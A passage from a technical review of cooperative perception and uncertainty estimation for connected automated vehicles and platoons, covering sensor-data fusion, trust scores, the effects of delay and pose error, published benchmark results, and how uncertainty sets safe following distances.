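If the difference is too large, the receiver can reject a report or give it less weight. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes an extension of Bayes' rule that includes the possibility that a report is spurious. If half of a faulty partner's reports are random, with "free" and "occupied" equally likely, a report of "occupied" multiplies the odds that the gap is occupied by about 2.5 instead of 18. The probability that it is occupied then rises from 10 to 22 per cent instead of to 67 per cent.

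Rejecting a report is risky when the receiver can't tell which one is wrong. *Covariance union* keeps both possibilities open by making the stated uncertainty large enough to cover either. For the vehicle at 20 or 23 metres, it returns the midpoint, 21.5 metres, with a variance of 0.25 + 1.5² = 2.5. The results of the three methods differ only in their stated uncertainty:

| Method | Estimate | Stated standard deviation |
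|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 21.5 m | 0.35 m |
| Covariance intersection, *ω* = ½ | 21.5 m | 0.50 m |
| Covariance union | 21.5 m | 1.58 m |

Only covariance union accounts for the three-metre disagreement. Its guarantee depends on at least one of the reports being sound, including its stated uncertainty. The midpoint between the two reports may be a place where neither car detected anything, so the planner has to use the whole range. "Free" and "occupied" have no midpoint, so the receiver has to keep both hypotheses until further readings show which is correct or it runs out of time and needs a fallback.

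### Trust scores and false data

A partner may send false data because of a fault or on purpose. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists trust, delay and lost messages among the constraints that determine whether a car can use shared information. A digital signature can show who sent a message but can't show whether the sender's camera was working.

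Comparing sources can catch some false data quickly. The radar check that Segata and colleagues use to detect an intruding car would also detect a partner broadcasting a position several metres off. Small or steady errors are harder to catch. In Gurung and colleagues' drone-tracking simulation, for example, the residual check did not reveal a bias of several metres.

A trust score summarizes the results of such comparisons over time. A simple version is (confirmed reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2). A new partner starts at 0.5, and after 98 confirmed reports its score is 0.99. If its camera then fails and the next five reports are wrong, the score is still 99/105, or 0.94. At ten messages a second, a partner can reach 0.99 in about ten seconds, so a high score offers little protection against a deliberate attacker. Giving recent reports more weight makes the score respond faster to failures,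 but also makes it drop after a few harmless errors.

A trust score based on agreement can also penalise a car that is correct. If three cars miss a motorcycle and a fourth reports it, the fourth loses trust because it contradicts the majority. A receiver should therefore lower a partner's score only for contradictions about objects that the receiver's own sensors could have detected.

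## Does sharing perception reduce errors?

Suppose a lorry blocks the joining car's view of a motorcycle in the gap, but another vehicle in the platoon can see the motorcycle. If that vehicle shares what it senses, the joining car can stay in its lane. Shared perception can also introduce errors. If the data is a second old, or the sender is wrong about its own position, the joining car may place the motorcycle in the next lane and treat the gap as free.

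### What the vehicles send

Vehicles can share perception at three levels:

- In *early fusion*, the partner sends raw sensor data, such as lidar points, and the receiver runs its detector on all the data together.
- In *intermediate fusion*, the partner sends features, which are the numbers that its neural network has calculated for each patch of road. The receiver's network combines them with its own features and then detects objects.
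- In *late fusion*, the partner sends finished detections, such as "motorcycle" with a position and speed, and the receiver merges them with its own.

Early fusion keeps the most information. If each of two vehicles receives only a few lidar echoes from the motorcycle, neither may detect it alone, and late fusion then has nothing to merge. The combined echoes may be enough. The drawback is the amount of data. Hao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception*, compared the levels for four simulated drones that forecast the movement of traffic below them:

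| What the drones share | Approximate data rate | Overlap of forecast and true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 32.6% |
| Finished outputs | 0.01 Mbit/s | 51.4% |
| Features (seven existing methods) | 100 Mbit/s | 44.3–54.0% |
| Raw images | 1,000 Mbit/s | 54.5% |

Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) report in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* that vehicle radio cannot carry raw sensor data in practice. Current standards, such as ETSI's collective perception messages, use late fusion. Late fusion also works between vehicles with different sensors and software, whereas one manufacturer's network may be unable to use features produced by another's. But Boban and colleagues describe late fusion as highly sensitive to errors in the vehicles' positions.

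### How far delay and pose errors move an object

Researchers usually judge a detection by how well its box overlaps the true one. They divide the area that the boxes share by the total area they cover, and count the detection as correct if the result reaches a limit such as 0.5 or 0.7. *Average precision* summarises the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and it falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. (Some papers write 0.96 instead of 96.)

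A car driving at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second, so a position of that age is wrong by more than two car lengths. Much shorter delays already matter. If a box 4.5 metres long shifts forwards by *d* metres, the overlap is

(4.5 − *d*) / (4.5 + *d*)

This falls to 0.7 at 0.8 metres and to 0.5 at 1.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, the car covers these distances in 40 and 75 milliseconds.

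The receiver can move the box forwards if it knows the car's speed and the age of the data, but an error remains if the car brakes in the meantime. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would leave an error of ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 0.75 metres after half a second and 3 metres after one second.

A pose error is a mistake in the sender's estimate of its position or heading. A wrong position shifts all its detections by the same amount, while a wrong heading rotates them around the sender. A heading error of 0.6 degrees shifts the reported position of an object 50 metres away sideways by 50 × sin 0.6° ≈ 0.5 metres. For a car 1.8 metres wide facing directly away from the sender, the overlap between the reported and true positions drops to about 0.55, which passes the limit of 0.5 but fails 0.7. At 100 metres the shift is twice as large. The receiver may then merge two positions that do not match, or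 register one car as two.

### Six ways in which sharing can fail

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared what a car detects alone with what it detects after sharing. They distinguish six error patterns:

| The car alone was | Missed object | Misplaced object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("misleading" errors) | Sharing removes a correct detection | Sharing moves a well-placed box | Sharing adds an object that does not exist |
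| Wrong ("miscorrected" errors) | The object stays undetected | The object is still in the wrong place | The false object remains |

Sharing caused the errors in the upper row. The errors in the lower row are at most missed opportunities for sharing to help, because their definition also covers objects that no partner could have seen.

Guo and colleagues tested six systems on OPV2V, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. In the mixed test, some vehicles had lidar and others had cameras.

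| System | Level of sharing | Lidar | Cameras | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw data | 96 | – | – |
| Late fusion | Finished detections | 96 | 73 | 87 |
| F-Cooper | Features | 87 | 49 | 68 |
| DiscoNet | Features | 92 | 51 | 70 |
| AttFusion | Features | 93 | 53 | 71 |
| V2X-ViT | Features | 96 | 60 | 89 |

Vehicles with the same type of sensor detected objects better together than alone. Groups with mixed sensor types detected objects better than a single car with cameras, but only some systems also outperformed a single car with lidar.

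Most errors were the car's own mistakes that sharing failed to correct. With V2X-ViT, the average number of objects that stayed misplaced rose from 0.1 per frame with lidar to 3.1 with cameras, which is consistent with distance being hard to judge from an image. Sharing also introduced new errors. Late fusion with cameras had the highest average precision of the camera systems, but on average it made two well-placed boxes worse and added 2.5 false objects per frame.

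In a second simulated dataset, another vehicle was a more useful partner than a roadside unit for sharing features or finished detections, but the roadside unit was more useful for sharing raw data.

### What happened in simulated drives

Guo and colleagues then used four of these systems as the perception for a simulated self-driving car. They kept only routes that the car could complete without a violation when its perception was perfect, so they could attribute failures to perception. Roadside units near the car supplied the shared data. In some runs this data arrived 500 to 1,000 milliseconds late, and in others it contained position errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis and heading errors of up to 0.6 degrees.

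The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The published collision rates correspond to between 5 and 8 collisions on 19 routes.

| System | Normal: score (collisions) | Delay: score (collisions) | Pose error: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 (5) | 72.9 (6) | 64.2 (8) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (5) | 71.2 (7) | 74.3 (6) |
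| F-Cooper | 75.9 (6) | 71.2 (6) | 62.5 (8) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (5) | 65.1 (8) | 77.2 (5) |
| Car alone | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) |

With normal communication, every form of sharing did better than driving alone. The collision rate was 28 per cent across the four systems, compared with 37 per cent for the single car. Delay and pose error each raised it to 36 per cent, removing almost all the benefit. V2X-ViT was the best system with normal communication and the worst with delayed data. Only late fusion scored above the single car in all three conditions, although it is reputed to be sensitive to position errors. However, the systems differ by only one to three collisions, so chance could easily have produced this ranking.

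In one of the collisions, the car was working with delayed data, missed a vehicle crossing a junction and hit it. Without the delay, it detected the vehicle and slowed down. In another collision, a pose error put a hidden pedestrian in the wrong place, and the car braked too late.

Guo and colleagues also counted perception errors in the last 10 seconds of each drive. With V2X-ViT and normal communication, the car left misplaced objects uncorrected 63 times on average in drives with a violation and 20 times in the others. Across all systems, each additional such error raised the odds of a violation by 1.9 per cent. At that rate, the difference of 43 errors would roughly double the odds. When data was late or misplaced, violations were most strongly linked to well-placed boxes that sharing had made worse. Each one raised the odds by about 14 per cent with delay and 17 per cent with pose error.

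The evidence for these links is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The researchers tested six kinds of error in three conditions, for a total of 18 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about one of these would show a link by chance. They found five links, so some are probably real, but none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. Heavy traffic could also increase both perception errors and collisions.

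### More objects found, more false alarms

In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) tested late fusion at a roundabout, combining a simulator with vehicle-in-the-loop experiments. They divided the area into cells and used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each cell was occupied, treating the vehicles' observations as independent.

| Vehicles sharing | Position noise | Occupied cells found | Cells marked occupied that really were |
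|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 0 m | 92% | 83% |
| 6 | 0 m | 94% | 87% |
| 1 | 2 m | 72% | 74% |
| 6 | 2 m | 81% | 70% |

Sharing perception reduced missed objects but increased false detections. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for a car about to change lanes, but less clearly worthwhile for the car behind, which may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist. The test did not include radio delays or losses.

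### Uncertainty estimates for shared detections

A planner also needs to know how uncertain a shared detection is. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*, presented the first method for estimating this, called Double-M. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a shared detector that outputs a covariance matrix for each corner of every box. This extends the predicted variances that single-vehicle detectors use.
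2. They retrain it several times on randomly chosen blocks of consecutive frames. Whole blocks preserve the similarity between neighbouring frames, which choosing single frames would destroy.
3. After each round, they record the detector's errors on separate validation data and calculate the covariance of those errors.
4. In operation, the software adds this fixed covariance to the mean of two others: the one predicted for the current corner and the average prediction on the validation data.

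The car therefore needs only one run of the network per frame, unlike with an ensemble.

Su and colleagues tested the method on simulated junctions with two to five connected vehicles. They scored uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the estimate assigned to each corner's true position, averaged over corners. The score is low only when the estimated spread matches the actual errors.

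| What vehicles share | Average precision (limit 0.5) | Uncertainty score (limit 0.5) | Uncertainty score (limit 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Features | 67.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Raw data | 70.4 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Sharing raw data gave the best detections and the worst uncertainty score. The three scores describe different sets of objects, so this result does not show that sharing raw data makes a car overconfident. Each score covers only detections that match a true object, and sharing adds matches that a single car would miss, probably many of them distant or half hidden. Suppose a car alone detects 60 easy objects with an average score of 4, and sharing adds 30 difficult ones with an average of 14. The overall average rises to 7.3, even though the estimates for the first 60 objects have not become worse.

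The table shows how much the choice of objects affects the score. For the car alone, raising the overlap limit from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the score from 6.9 to 4.9 with the same detector, because the worst-placed boxes drop out. A fair comparison would use only the objects that all three detectors found and count the missed ones separately. The result for shared features is more encouraging, because the score improved even though sharing probably added difficult objects.

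Comparisons between uncertainty methods are more reliable when the level of sharing is the same. With shared features, the network's predicted covariances alone scored 10.0, and Double-M improved this to 5.1. Double-M adds a fixed amount of spread to every estimate, so the improvement suggests that the predicted covariances were too small.

### Using uncertainty to weight and select data

Many systems give more weight to features from places where the sender's detector is confident, so a false detection with a high score also receives a high weight. *UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) bases the weights on lidar point density instead. A network learns to predict where few laser echoes return, for example because an object is far away or hidden, and assigns high uncertainty there. If the uncertainty for the gap is 0.8 in the joining car and 0.2 in its partner, the partner's features receive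 80 per cent of the weight. Many echoes from an empty road also count as good evidence that nothing is there.

The researchers tested this on recordings from real roads. When they replaced the confidence values in two existing systems with their own uncertainty values, average precision at the 0.7 limit rose from 55.6 to 58.9 in one and from 48.9 to 54.7 in the other. The complete UECP system scored 77.6 at the 0.5 limit on the DAIR-V2X collection, compared with 54.2 without sharing. It also scored higher than the competing systems when the researchers added position noise of up to 1 metre or delays of up to 500 milliseconds.

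However, point density does not reveal either fault. A partner with a clear view receives a high weight even if its message is half a second old or its position estimate is wrong. The uncertainty value is also not a calibrated probability of error, so a planner could not use it directly to decide whether to change lanes.

Hao and colleagues use uncertainty to decide what to send. Each drone gives each place a need score, which is high where its sensors cover the place poorly or its detector is uncertain. Its partner gives each place a supply score, which is high where it has confident detections. The software multiplies the two scores, so a need of 0.9 and a supply of 0.8 give 0.72, and sends information only about the places with the highest results. In the simulated forecasting task, this reached an overlap of 53.5 per cent, nearly as high as with raw images, while sending about 0.01 Mbit/s.

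Uncertainty explains only part of that result. In a test that added the parts one by one, the detector's uncertainty raised the overlap from 49.6 to 50.1 per cent, while the locations of the partner's detections raised it to 51.9. Sharing raw data also had a much larger advantage on real recordings from a drone and two cars than in the simulator. On these recordings, the method reached an average precision of 36.2, compared with 34.8 for the best rival and 58.2 for sharing raw data. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the real-world test measured object detection, a different task.

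### Correcting old and misplaced data

Delay and pose error interact. A system that corrects a delay starts from the sender's stated position, and if that is wrong, it moves the object forwards from the wrong place. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CoAnchor*, therefore correct both together:

1. The receiver matches the objects in a late message with those it detected itself at the same past moment.
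2. It calculates the shift and rotation that best align the matched objects' recent paths.
3. It moves the partner's objects forwards to the present, assuming constant speed.
4. It compares them with its own current detections, using the same ratio as the residual check of a Kalman filter.
5. It lowers the weight of pairs that disagree and repeats the alignment.

Li and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to V2V4Real, a collection of recordings from two cars on real roads. The table gives average precision at the 0.5 limit.

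| Method | No added errors | 200 ms delay, noise of 0.6 m and 0.6° |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| CoAnchor | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Separate corrections for pose and delay | 74.8 | 61.0 |
| TraF-Align (corrects delay) | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| V2X-ViT | 78.3 | 53.8 |
| CoAlign (corrects pose) | 72.6 | 53.6 |

With added errors, CoAnchor kept 7 of the 18 points that sharing had gained. Five other methods, three of them in the table, scored lower than the car did without sharing. Correction can itself reduce accuracy. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and no added pose noise, running CoAlign before TraF-Align lowered average precision from 78.8 to 73.2 because wrongly matched objects distorted the alignment.

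The checks in steps 1 and 4 need objects that both vehicles can see. The improved alignment helps to place a motorcycle that only the partner can see, but the joining car cannot compare it with a detection of its own. CoAnchor keeps such objects and predicts their positions by assuming constant speed, so the predicted position will be wrong if the motorcycle brakes.

### Real roads and real radio links

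Li and colleagues used real sensor data but chose the delays themselves. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the radio link as well. They drove three connected cars past a roadside unit at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, then calculated how long each system's messages would take over this link. The table gives average precision at the 0.5 limit for a car with all three partners.

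| System | Data per frame | Time to send | Unlimited link | Measured link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

Even with one partner, the fastest system took 298 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels about 6 metres. V2VNet's detection score fell from 33 with the roadside unit alone to 23 with all three partners, because the extra data increased the delay. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues sent so little data that the radio could carry it easily, but lost packets and delay still reduced accuracy.

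The size of the benefit depends on which single-car detector is used for comparison. With two older detectors, a car alone scored between 18 and 24, so most systems appear to gain greatly from sharing, even over the measured link. With a newer lidar detector, a car alone scored 38 for 3D boxes and 56 for boxes seen from above.

Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, replayed these recordings to find which data it matters most to deliver on time. They kept CoSDH's late messages and added a small stream, with about 6 per cent of the data, that arrived without delay. The stream recovered about 80 per cent of the accuracy lost to delay when the sender chose places that had changed since the receiver's last data. It recovered less than 5 per cent when the sender chose places by detection confidence, and up to 8 per cent when it chose at random. Detection confidence can favour objects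 such as parked cars, which the late messages already put in the right place.

In a smaller test, average precision rose by 1.1 points when the receiver selected the places where it expected its old data to be most wrong, compared with 9.0 points when the sender selected the changes. This is a reason for caution about schemes in which the receiver requests data according to its own uncertainty, because it cannot observe changes out of its sight. But for the sender to select the changes, it must know exactly what the receiver already has. The replay assumed that the sender knows when each message arrives, which is harder to ensure on a radio link that loses packets.

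### How much of the benefit is real?

Published scores for the same method can differ widely. On V2V4Real at the 0.5 limit, V2X-ViT scores 37.2 in the *UECP* paper, below that paper's 44.0 for no sharing. In the *CoAnchor* paper it scores 78.3, above that paper's 59.9 for no sharing. Different training and test settings, such as timing, may explain this. A survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a V2V4Real result of 66.5 with synchronised data and 58.6 without.

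Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, tested sharing on one simulated and two real datasets. On the real data, they put its benefit at 7 to 15 points. At junctions in DAIR-V2X, one roadside unit raised average precision for cars from 68.5 to 75.6. On V2X-Real, published results rise from 21.2 to 35.8. Their own first test on V2X-Real showed a gain of only 1.6 points, partly because it merged cars, pedestrians and trucks into one category and excluded distant objects, for which a second viewpoint helps most, and partly because they had trained the model on less data.

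Simulations can make sharing look more robust than it is. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted one partner's data in the simulated collection, average precision fell by only 0.7 points, probably because several other vehicles saw the same objects. Filters that excluded partners with low trust scores lowered average precision by 13 to 21 points, since they mostly discarded useful data. On a large real road corridor, only about 6 per cent of vehicles were connected, so a car may have one partner or none, and no other partners' data to correct a faulty message. In one part of V2X-Real, 27 per cent of frames had no partner within range.

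Recordings from real roads show whether a car would have detected the motorcycle, but they cannot show whether sharing prevents collisions, because the recorded car cannot brake in response. Live tests can show this. Yang, Xu and Yang mention one system, V2X-ReaLO, whose developers measured message size and delay online over a Wi-Fi link. Boban and colleagues report extensive trials of 5G along European transport corridors and limited deployments of vehicle communication in several markets, but no deployment on a massive scale.

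## What should a system do with an uncertainty estimate?

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if it changes how the car drives. In a platoon, it would most obviously change the distance to the vehicle ahead. The more uncertain the estimate of how hard that vehicle can brake, the greater the distance needs to be. Engineers can calculate this distance, so they can also work out by how many metres a better estimate shortens it.

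### The safe distance between two vehicles

Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, use a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. It gives the distance a follower needs to stop behind a leader that brakes as hard as it can:

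*d* = *v*₂*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₂ + *at*)² / (2*b*₂) − *v*₁² / (2*b*₁)

- *v*₂*t* is the distance the follower covers at speed *v*₂ during its reaction time *t*.
- ½*at*² is the extra distance if the follower happens to be accelerating at rate *a* during that time.
- (*v*₂ + *at*)² / (2*b*₂) is the follower's braking distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at rate *b*₂.
- *v*₁² / (2*b*₁) is the braking distance of the leader, which drives at speed *v*₁ and brakes at rate *b*₁. The formula subtracts it because the leader also moves forward before it stops.

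If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The leader's braking depends on its brakes and on the grip between its tyres and the road. If grip is the only limit, *b*₁ is the friction coefficient *μ* times 9.81 m/s². Groß and colleagues assume that *μ* is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.14 on ice, and at most 1.1.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second. The follower reacts in 0.1 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The first three terms add up to 2 + 0.01 + 34.0 = 36.0 metres. A leader with a friction of 1.1 stops within 18.5 metres, so the follower needs a gap of about 17.5 metres. With a friction of 0.8, the leader takes 25.5 metres to stop, so a gap of about 10.5 metres is enough.

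Underestimating the leader's grip is therefore dangerous, while overestimating it only wastes road space. If the follower's software assumes 0.8 but the true value is 1.1, the gap is 7 metres too short. In the formula's worst case, the follower would hit the stopped leader at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h).

Overestimating the follower's own grip is dangerous because the car then needs more distance to stop than the software expects. *VLM-CASE* (2026) therefore ties the follower's assumed braking to the condition of the road surface, and adds a margin that grows with speed and disappears when visibility is perfect. A follower on snow with a friction of 0.4 brakes at 3.9 m/s² and needs 54 metres to stop. If the leader reaches a dry patch and brakes with a friction of 1.1, the safe gap is about 35.5 metres. Software that lowered the leader's friction to 0.4 but still assumed 6 m/s² for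 its own car would calculate a negative safe gap and therefore allow any gap.

### Four designs for an uncertain value

Groß and colleagues consider a learned component that estimates the leader's friction, and define uncertainty as the probability that the estimate is too low. A small piece of software between this component and the distance calculation decides which value to pass on. They describe four designs for it:

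| Design | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | One value and its uncertainty | Replaces the value with the worst case if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | The same, plus information about the situation | Does the same with a limit that depends on the situation |
| Safety margin selector | The uncertainty of every possible value | Chooses a value whose uncertainty is within a fixed limit |
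| Adaptive safety margin selector | The same, plus information about the situation | Does the same with a limit that depends on the situation |

An example shows the difference between supervisors and selectors. Suppose the estimated friction is 0.8, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the chance that the true friction exceeds the value used must be at most 1 in 100,000. The component adds its own safety margin and outputs 0.88. The true friction has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being higher, so a supervisor rejects 0.88 and uses 1.1, which requires 17.5 metres. A selector can raise the value slightly to 0.885, which meets the limit and requires only 13 metres.

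A limit that depends on the situation makes sense because the same mistake does less harm at walking pace than on a motorway. Czarnecki and Salay want engineers to derive the limits from the crash risk in each driving situation. But if engineers divide driving into very narrow situations, each one looks rare, and the engineers may set the limits too loosely. Groß and colleagues point to a clause in a car safety standard that warns against this.

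The car also has to recognise which situation it is in. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a circular problem in designs of this kind, in which the system needs trustworthy perception to check quantities that come from perception.

When several quantities are uncertain, the designs have to divide the permitted uncertainty among them. If four quantities split a limit of 1 in 100,000 equally, each gets 1 in 400,000, even when one of them needs hardly any of its share. Groß and colleagues suggest calculating the uncertainty of the safe distance itself and applying a single limit to that.

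### How many metres the designs save

Groß and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation of two vehicles already driving in a platoon at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. The friction estimates had normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the best roads and 0.075 on ice. The accepted uncertainty was 1 in 100,000 for the half of the time that a driver supervised the system, and 1 in a million for the rest.

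| How the follower chooses the leader's friction | Average distance, 0.1 s reaction time | Average distance, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Learned estimate, same uncertainty in all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
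| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, because the estimate affects only the leader's braking distance. The saving is 29 per cent of the shorter distance and 13 per cent of the longer one. Most of the advantage over a simple supervisor comes from using the full distribution, which saves about 2 metres. Adapting the limit to the situation saves only about 0.3 metres.

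Groß and colleagues suggest that shortening the distance between vehicles by 13 per cent could raise road capacity by about the same amount. This is roughly right for cars but too high for lorries, which are longer and so take up more road themselves. For lorries 16 metres long, the gain would be about 10 per cent.

The learned estimate does not always improve on the worst-case assumption. None of the designs did better than that assumption when the estimated friction was 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations, which would put the safe value at 1.33, above the physical maximum of 1.1. On a dry road with a friction of 0.8 and a limit of 1 in a million, the benefit almost disappears once the standard deviation reaches about 0.06.

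The averages also depend on the assumed weather, so a wetter region would get different savings. Groß and colleagues assign 300 days a year to dry weather, 100 to light rain, 60 to snow and 5 to heavy or freezing rain. These add up to 465 days, so they can only be used as relative weights.

### Can estimators meet such strict limits?

The estimators described so far are far from meeting either threshold. In the study of traffic-sign images, the improved uncertainty wrapper's limit of 0.72 per cent was 720 times the looser threshold and 7,200 times the stricter one. A supervisor that received such estimates would reject them all and always use the worst case. Friction may be easier to estimate than traffic signs, but supporting a limit of one in a million by counting errors would still take millions of test cases for each group of conditions.

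The simulation avoids this problem by assuming a normal distribution, which lets it calculate the probability of very rare errors from a standard deviation. Engineers can measure a standard deviation with a few hundred tests, but these reveal almost nothing about errors that occur once in a million cases. If errors are normally distributed, a margin of 4.75 standard deviations limits the probability of an error beyond the margin to one in a million. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation and assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, they need a margin of about 1,000 standard deviations to guarantee the same limit.

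The shape of the error distribution matters because a margin based on the spread may not cover rare gross errors. Suppose the component mistakes dry asphalt for snow once in 10,000 cases and estimates a friction of 0.41 instead of 0.8. The simulation's assumptions imply a spread of about 0.05 for snow, so the selector would add a margin and choose roughly 0.66. This is still below the true 0.8, so the real error rate would be at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the stricter limit.

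Groß and colleagues also leave open how errors at different moments depend on each other. This matters because the same error rate per estimate can lead to very different crash risks. If the component makes ten estimates a second and each is too low with an independent probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one such error in an hour is about 3.5 per cent. An error lasting a tenth of a second does little harm, because the car barely moves closer in that time. If the same patch of road makes the estimates too low for a minute, there may be fewer separate errors, but the car has time to get dangerously close.

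The looser limit for supervised driving is doubtful at short distances. A driver might notice that the gap has been too small for a while, but can hardly help if the leader brakes suddenly. According to the simulation's figures, a follower with a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds needs a gap of about 29 metres, but the platoon leaves about 10.

### Estimating the risk of the moment

The safe-distance formula assumes that the leader could brake at full force at any time. SINADRA, a method that Reich and Trapp (2020) introduced in *SINADRA*, instead estimates how dangerous the current situation is. It uses a Bayesian network to connect circumstances with what other road users are likely to do. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the method into software that works in these steps:

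1. It determines the type of situation, such as following another vehicle.
2. It estimates what the other vehicle intends to do, using causes that are visible before its movement changes. A traffic jam further ahead could be such a cause.
3. It generates possible paths for that vehicle, with their probabilities.
4. It calculates the resulting risk.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software in a driving simulator by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front brakes.

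Groß and colleagues propose feeding perception uncertainty into such a network. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader's grip estimate is too low. If the leader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of braking at full force in the next ten seconds, the chance that both happen is 1 in 10 million. Near a traffic jam, the chance of full braking might be 1 in 1,000, which raises the combined chance to 1 in 100,000. The car could then keep a short gap on an open road and lengthen it near the jam.

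This makes an imperfect estimator more useful, but it requires reliable figures for how often drivers brake hard. It also multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent, although bad weather can make hard braking more common and grip harder to estimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a related example, in which a car that loses control of its steering tries to brake to a stop as a fallback. If a slippery road caused the steering problem, the brakes will also work poorly.

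*ReSonAte* (2021) describes another way to calculate risk while driving, using diagrams that link threats, safeguards and consequences. In a simulator, its estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. However, the method does not yet account for uncertainty about the car's state, so a wrong input could produce a misleadingly low risk estimate without any warning.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose using such risk estimates to adjust the parameters of fixed rules like RSS. They argue that the fixed rules can make a car overly cautious, since human drivers often break them in normal traffic. A simple, conventionally built safety layer would still have to prevent accidents if the more sophisticated estimate failed. This division of work is sensible, but it limits the gain, because the car can never drive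 closer to other vehicles than the simple layer permits.

### Carrying uncertainty into the manoeuvre

A planner can use the whole range of forecasts to choose its path. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built one that considers several possible futures for every nearby vehicle. For each future and each moment, it calculates an ellipse that should contain the nearby vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of that vehicle and its own, and looks for a path that stays outside it. The next control command has to suit all the futures, but later commands can differ from one future to another.

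The ellipse grows with the stated uncertainty. If another car's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in every direction, a 95 per cent region extends 1.2 metres from the predicted centre. If the stated variance is five times as large, the region extends 2.7 metres. On a road with narrow lanes, that difference can determine whether the system's own car overtakes or waits.

Shah and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator with two similar forecasting models. Only one, HAICU, can account for uncertainty about an object's type, such as whether it is a car or a cyclist. With forecasts eight seconds ahead, the planner's overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with the other model, Trajectron++. A simple forecast that every vehicle keeps its speed scored 0.72. However, the simulator's data contained no information about uncertain object types, so HAICU could not use that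 input. Its higher score therefore does not show that passing on this uncertainty during the drive improved the driving.

Both learned models were poorly calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.13 to 0.20, where 0 is perfect, and Shah and colleagues found them too cautious. When they reduced HAICU's variances to a third, the car covered 68 per cent of the distance an expert driver would have, up from 60 per cent, but the average time to a possible collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. The driving score rose from 0.73 to 0.77, which could be chance. When they instead multiplied the original variances by five, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

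Unlike SINADRA, this planner needs no separate risk figure, because the chosen path already reflects the forecasts. Unlike the four designs of Groß and colleagues, it can respond by steering or slowing down as well as by assuming a worse value. But calibration errors directly affect the driving, and if the forecasts miss a possible future, the planner has no ellipse to avoid for it.

### When radio contact fails

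A platoon also has to react when information stops arriving. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* proposes ranking the operating modes and having each car choose the best one still available. A car that loses contact with the platoon can fall back to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses only the car's own sensors. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) describes earlier systems that make this switch automatically and proposes a lidar-based controller that runs alongside the normal one.

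The gap then has to grow, because the car reacts later to braking further ahead. In the earlier example with a friction of 1.1, each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds about 2.7 metres to the safe distance. A reaction time of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 would increase the safe distance from 17.5 to 28.5 metres.

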